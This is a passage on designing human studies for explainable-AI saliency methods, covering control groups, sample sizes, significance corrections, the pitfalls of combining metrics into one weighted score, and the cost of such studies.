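The two control groups rule out different mistakes. Suppose people correctly predict 70% of a network's labels with a new kind of map, 60% with no map, and 69% with equally colourful maps that ignore the network. Most of the new map's benefit then probably comes from people looking at the pictures more carefully, which a study with only one control group could miss.

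Researchers should also decide how many people they need before they start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's scores vary by 15 percentage points and the smallest gain worth having is 10 points, $n=16\times 0.15^2/0.10^2=36$. A gain of 5 points would need 144 people per group.

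Asking each person more questions helps, but only up to a point. In this example, with 20 questions per person and an accuracy of around 60%, luck accounts for about half of the variance. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance due to luck and reduce the number of people needed from 36 to about 27. The rest of the variance comes from differences between people, which only more people can average out.

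A study that compares several methods with two control groups also needs a stricter significance level, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. For three methods and six comparisons, the standard correction raises the required group size from 36 to about 55 people, or 275 across all five groups.

### Why one combined score can mislead

After the human study, each method has at least two results, and it is tempting to combine them. Dembinsky and colleagues found proposals for weighted sums, harmonic means and scores rescaled against a random or perfect explanation, but no consensus on how to combine metrics. Consider two methods, with a human task in which guessing gives 0.50:

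| | Faithfulness | Human task | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Method B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Faithfulness has a weight of 60%, so method A's weighted score is $0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.50=0.77$. Method A wins, although people did no better than guessing with its explanations. It would win with any weight on faithfulness above about 56%.

A gets 0.20 points just for reaching chance, which is part of the problem. Rescaling the human scores so that chance is 0 and perfect performance is 1 gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.50. The weighted totals become 0.57 for A and 0.65 for B, so B ranks higher. But a researcher who put more than about 71% of the weight on faithfulness would still choose A, because a weighted sum always lets a high enough score on one measure make up for complete failure on the other.

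Setting a minimum score for each measure prevents this. If both scores have to be at least 0.60, method A fails and method B passes. Researchers can then use the weights to choose among the methods that pass, where a small loss on one measure may be worth a larger gain on the other.

The minimum score for the human task should depend on the control groups as well as on chance. If people without explanations already score 0.74, method B's 0.75 is no reason to use it. With only 36 people per group and the same spread as before, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.035, so even a gain of 0.05 could easily be luck.

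Combining automated metrics with each other doesn't solve the problem either. Liedeker and colleagues found that adding metrics often made predictions of people's ratings less accurate.

### When a human study is worth the cost

Once people have supplied the ratings, a predictor needs very little computing time. Training PASTA took about 17 minutes on one graphics processor, and running it took 36 seconds. But it first needed hundreds of thousands of ratings, which came from 24 people in one country. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with cultural background, so a hospital, for example, couldn't assume that PASTA predicts what its doctors would think of an explanation.

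Screening makes human studies much cheaper. Under the assumptions above, testing all 20 of PASTA's methods against two control groups would take about 1,650 people, because 40 comparisons require an even stricter correction. Testing three methods that passed the screening would take 275. At \$5 per volunteer, the larger study would cost \$8,250 and the smaller one \$1,375. At \$150 per specialist, they would cost \$247,500 and \$41,250, and few research groups could afford the larger study or find enough specialists for it.

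Some questions don't need a human study. A developer who wants to know whether a faster version of a method gives the same maps can compare the maps directly. A method that scores no better than random pixels on faithfulness isn't ready to be tested with people. A learned predictor may be good enough for choosing between colour schemes for the same importance scores.

A human study is worth running when someone claims that an explanation helps people, or when people will rely on it for important decisions. It is also worth running when the remaining methods look very different, such as a heatmap and a set of concept examples, because automated metrics give little indication of which one people can use. For specialist work, a study with laypeople can find obvious problems cheaply, but the final test needs the intended users and a task close to their real one. If no method does better than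 showing no explanation, it is reasonable to leave the explanation out, which also saves users reading time.
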